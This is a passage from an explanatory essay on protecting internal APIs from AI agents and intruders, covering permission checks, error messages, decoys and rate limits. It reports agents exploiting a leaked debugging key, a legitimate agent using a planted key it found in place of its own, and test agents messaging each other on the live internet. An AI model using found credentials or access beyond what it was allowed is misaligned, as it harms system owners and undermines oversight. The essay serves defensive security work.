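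A permission check determines whether a caller may perform a specific action. For example, a support worker might be allowed to refund order 1001 but not order 2001, which belongs to a customer in another region. A check at login can't distinguish the two because the order number arrives later, so the endpoint has to check every request. If the check itself hits an error, the endpoint should refuse the request. *Improper Error Handling*, from the web security nonprofit OWASP, describes letting the caller through in this case as a common problem.

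Least privilege means giving each identity only the permissions its work requires. A program that shows customers the status of their refunds needs permission to read refund records but not to issue refunds. Agents make this harder. The agent in the example reads the wiki with the engineer's access but calls endpoints with its own token, which may combine the permissions of all the agent's users. The junior engineer could then get the agent to issue a refund that the company would never let a junior engineer issue. tianpan.co recommends that the agent use the requesting user's permissions for any action beyond reading.

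Limits on what each identity can do reduce the damage when a caller passes all the checks and still does something wrong. Suppose a support account may issue 20 refunds an hour of up to $200 each. A thief who steals the account, or an agent that misunderstands its task, can cost the company at most $4,000 an hour. With no limit on the number of refunds, one request per second could cost $720,000 an hour.

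In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested whether closing a security hole helps when the attacker already knows the interface. Ghifiardi instructed a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to export records from a mock service and gave it the addresses it needed. The export required a valid key, but a debugging endpoint gave the key to anyone who requested it. The agent exported the records in all 20 sessions with the hole open and in none of the 20 with it closed. This result nearly follows from the design, since the service had only one planted weakness. A real system may have several, and its owner has to find them before closing them.

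### Finding endpoints and the pages that describe them

Most lists of APIs are incomplete. An owner can start a better one from the source code, which contains the endpoints that developers wrote, and the traffic logs, which show which endpoints still receive requests. Endpoints that receive requests but have no responsible team need to be assigned one. The owner can consider switching off endpoints that receive no requests, after checking that no yearly job depends on them.

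tianpan.co adds an inventory of the documents that mention each endpoint, including diagrams, screenshots and exported chats. A page that nobody has opened for three years may seem harmless, but a search system can put it into an agent's prompt as soon as its words match a question. Combining the two inventories shows the owner where to begin, as in this invented example:

| Endpoint | What a caller needs | Pages that describe it | Next step |
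|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | Own credential and permission for the order | 12 | None |
| Refunds | Any internal token | 5 | Fix access control now |
| Old export job | Nothing | 0 | Switch off, or fix if still in use |

Removing the five pages about refunds would be quicker than fixing the endpoint, but it would only restore the secrecy, and the company's own staff would lose the information too. The essay also recommends giving agents a separate, curated collection of documents. That makes sense for pages about sensitive systems, but applied broadly it would withhold much of the material that makes an internal agent useful, and somebody would have to keep two collections up to date.

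The inventory should also cover agents, since employees may run some that nobody has approved. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a rule for finding them on company computers, which flags programs that look up the address of a language-model service and then start a command shell. Such monitoring can't detect agents that run inside virtual machines or entirely in the cloud.

Services on the public internet need access control from their first day. *OllamaDrama* (2026) cites a decoy that imitated five AI services and received 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days. Attackers know what those services look like, so a company's one-off endpoint would probably attract fewer requests.

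### Searching one's own platform with agents

Owners can use the same skill that threatens them. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports on a two-week exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its engineers had several models look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of the institute's research platform, with no real users or data. They assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data. The engineers tried three methods:

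- a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code;
- an autonomous agent explored the running system;
- a security researcher worked with a model and approved each action before it ran.

The last two methods uncovered a previously unknown flaw that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the whole path for under £150 in computing charges. Computing charges for the entire exercise were less than £1,000, though staff time must have cost far more.

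Source code review produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical" and also the most noise. AISI gives no count of false reports, but an experienced engineer judged many of the reports less serious than the model had rated them or impossible to exploit in practice. Some described deliberate compromises by the team or weaknesses that another part of the code already covered. Sorting the reports required the most experienced engineers, so this method took the most human time even though it was the easiest to start. An owner with a small team may therefore get more from an agent that has to demonstrate a flaw on a staging copy than from one that lists possible flaws.

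A similar search might also cost an intruder about £150, if they had the same access and a capable model. But the owner can search first, with the source code and without having to hide.

### How much should an error message reveal?

An error that gives the correct field name saves legitimate agents and intruders alike several attempts. *PrediQL* (2025), a tool that uses a language model to test GraphQL services, stores each error with the query that caused it and includes both in the prompt for the next query. The owner can run such a tool to find flaws before release, but an intruder could use the errors in the same way.

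Some details in error messages are of no use to legitimate callers. MITRE's catalogue of common software weaknesses includes error messages that contain sensitive information about a system's environment, users or data. The service can write those details to its own log and return a reference number instead.

Differences between error messages can also reveal protected information. In OWASP's example, a site returns "file not found" for a missing file and "access denied" for a forbidden one, so a visitor can learn which forbidden files exist. Returning "not found" in both cases removes this clue, but a legitimate agent without permission may then keep trying other identifiers instead of stopping and telling its user. A sensible compromise is to return "not found" for anything the caller has no right to know about, and "access denied" for a forbidden action on something the caller can already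 see.

For the remaining details, such as field names and formats, an owner has three main options.

| Policy | Legitimate agent | Outsider without a login | Intruder with a stolen login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague errors for everyone | Has to guess | Has to guess | Has to guess |
| Detailed errors after login | Gets help | Has to guess | Gets help |
| Published documentation | Rarely has to guess | Knows the format but has no access | Knows the format |

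Giving everyone vague errors does more harm than good when a service has many legitimate users. In the delivery example, bare rejections raised the average number of attempts from about 2 to 10.5. If the agents of 400 customers each had to learn the format once, they would send about 3,400 extra requests in total, while a single intruder would send only eight or nine more. The customers' failed guesses would also fill the logs and make the intruder's guesses harder to notice.

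Returning detailed errors only to callers who have logged in avoids most of this, and the service can connect each of those callers' failed requests to an identity. *RFC 9457* (Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal) defines a standard format for API errors that separates a machine-readable fault type from the explanation. A service could return the type to everyone and the explanation only to logged-in callers.

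Published documentation makes detailed errors less necessary. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested how five OpenAI models continued 168 tasks after a failed tool call, varying the error message but always providing the tool descriptions. When the call itself was faulty, the wording hardly mattered. For example, when a required field was missing, the agents completed 86% of the tasks after "Operation failed." and 88% after a message that gave the cause. In OpaqueToolsBench, agents without parameter descriptions seem to have depended on errors to work out the parameters.

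When the problem lay outside the call, the wording of the error message strongly affected how many tasks the agents completed. After reaching a rate limit, they completed 6% of tasks if the message was "Wait before retrying." and 88% if it also specified which call to repeat. (The test did not enforce a wait, so the gain might be smaller with a real service.) When a login had expired, they completed 82% if the message gave only the cause, but 45% if it also told them to run a terminal command, which they could not do. The largest model, GPT-6 Astra, fell from 75% to 6%, although it had a login tool that would have solved the problem. Xu and Wu also surveyed 150 widely used MCP servers and found that 62 of the 67 next steps suggested in login errors called for a command, a configuration change or a web page.

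Owners can therefore avoid much of the dilemma. Messages about waiting or logging in again can be clear without revealing anything useful about the design. For faulty requests, good documentation gives callers most of the help that a detailed error would, and an owner whose access control works can publish it at acceptable risk. Detailed errors after login suit interfaces that the owner doesn't want to document publicly. Vague errors are best kept for callers who have not logged in.

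### Decoys

RedHerring hides its decoys in source code. An owner can also plant them in a running system, for example as an endpoint that no real program uses or a key that grants no access. Legitimate users have no reason to use these decoys, so any use suggests an intruder.

Tests from 2026 differ widely in how much decoys protect the real system. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) placed a decoy endpoint next to a real, vulnerable one and adapted the decoy's replies to the attacker's behaviour. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model to extend a decoy as the attacker explored it, so that each new file or record fit what the attacker had already seen. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) had a model read an application's source code in advance and plan decoys for it. Once a client touches a decoy, or attacks a part of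 the application the plan marks as risky, a router sends all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Fixed decoys, tested alongside AgentSnare | 29 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gingerbread House, against Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
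| Gingerbread House, against the ARTEX attack framework | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Most of AgentTrap's modest effect came from two of the eight attack agents. AgentSnare absorbed half of the attackers' tool calls, but the flaw in the real system stayed open. Each attacker had three attempts of 200 calls, and a longer attack might have got through. The last row of the table includes nine tasks that had no valid run with the defence in place. However, on another set of 20 tasks, ARTEX succeeded on 15 without the defence and none with it.

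In about half of the ARTEX runs with decoys, the attack succeeded against the copy rather than the real system. Preparing the decoys cost roughly $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application. The remaining danger comes from requests that reach the real system before the router acts, a median of five or six in the ARTEX tests. Roh and colleagues did not compare their system with one that blocks a detected attacker, so the benefit of diverting attackers instead of blocking them is unknown.

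Ghifiardi made such a comparison with a third set of 20 sessions, in which the debugging endpoint returned a planted key instead of the real one. The agent exported nothing, as when Ghifiardi had only closed the leak. But in 19 of the sessions it used the planted key, and the service identified the agent and cut it off. Closing the leak prevented the theft, and the decoy let the owner detect the attempt. In an earlier trial with the leak still open, a larger model ignored decoys placed elsewhere and took the real key, though that trial had only one run per setup.

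Detection can also reveal which AI tools an intruder is using. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that identify which of 15 models is behind an attack about 90% of the time. In a separate test, they identified the software around the model, from four candidates, 92% of the time. This could help defenders track the same tools across incidents.

Agents also weaken the assumption that only intruders touch decoys. One of Ghifiardi's legitimate agents had the correct key in its instructions but used a planted one it found, and lost its access. Even a low rate of such mistakes can make most alarms false. Suppose that one session in 1,000 is an attack and that 95% of attackers use the decoy. If 1% of legitimate agents also use it, only about 9% of alarms will come from attacks. If 0.01% do, about 90% will. Responses to a decoy alarm should therefore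 be easy to reverse, like Ghifiardi's 15-minute suspension of a single client.

Decoys may also become less effective as attackers learn to expect them. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which guidance on spotting decoys raised an agent's success at identifying widely available ones from 19% to 97%. AgentSnare did better against the same agent, which succeeded on three of 15 targets without the decoy and none with it. Decoys built for one application are evidently more effective than standard ones, but attackers will adapt to these as well.

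### Rate limits, alerts and changing interfaces

A rate limit slows guessing. If an endpoint's address is one of 10,000 plausible names, a program that tries them in random order at ten guesses a second takes about eight minutes on average to find it. If the service allows only 20 failed requests a day, the same search takes about 250 days. But if an agent's knowledge of conventions gives it an even chance of finding the name within 20 guesses, it has an even chance of succeeding on the first day. Rate limits therefore protect random secrets, such as tokens, much better than names that a developer chose because they made sense. Their effectiveness also depends on how well the owner controls who can obtain an identity.

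Alerts on unusual guessing can catch slow attackers as well as fast ones if they track the right signs. During the AISI exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines, flagged repeated attempts to take on other credentials and some unexpected traffic. A burst of "not found" errors is weak evidence by itself. In Roh and colleagues' tests, a harmless program that followed links looked suspicious in two of 117 runs because one application's pages contained broken links. Alerts work better when they combine several signs, such as one identity trying many field names and then several credentials. Good documentation also helps, because legitimate agents that don't have to guess leave cleaner logs.

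Changing the interface regularly is the least promising of these measures. The wholesaler's 400 customers would have to update their programs each time, while a capable agent might need only a few requests to learn the new names. Frequently replacing tokens gives the benefit of change without requiring anyone to rewrite their code.

### What those who deploy agents owe

Some unwanted calls come from the company's own agents, and the people who deploy those agents can do much of the work of protecting the system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, divides responsibility among those who build, deploy and use agents. It makes deployers responsible for running agents in isolated environments, giving them only the access they need, monitoring them for abnormal behaviour, checking their inputs and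 outputs, and, where appropriate, keeping logs that investigators can use after an incident.

The brief recommends placing firm limits outside the model's reasoning, where no text in the prompt can override them. The coding agents that called other teams' private APIs might have obeyed an instruction not to, but nobody had written one. A credential that works only for approved endpoints does not depend on such an instruction. A network that refuses every request outside the agent's task would also limit an agent that finds an exposed key, as Ghifiardi's legitimate agent did.

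Such limits make an agent less useful, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. An agent that may call only approved endpoints can't work out how to use a forgotten one, even when its owner wants that help. Deployers can keep some of this benefit by letting agents explore a staging copy and requiring a person to approve each newly discovered endpoint before agents use it on the real system. The staging copy has to be properly isolated from live systems. CyberScoop reports that AISI's test agents left public messages for one another on the live internet, which the institute had deliberately given them access to.

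The brief also recommends human approval before irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as a refund. It warns that people may approve requests without reading them, which gives only an illusion of oversight. Reviewers would probably pay more attention if only refunds above $200 needed approval than if every refund did.

Two of the brief's open questions affect owners directly. One is whether systems can grant an agent each permission only for the step that needs it and withdraw it right after. The other is how a service can identify the user behind an agent's request. Common login systems are designed for predictable software and a single known caller, but an agent may act for one user and pass part of the work through other agents before it reaches the service. Until the service can identify that user, the refund endpoint may approve a request based on the agent's permissions when it should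 be checking the junior engineer's.
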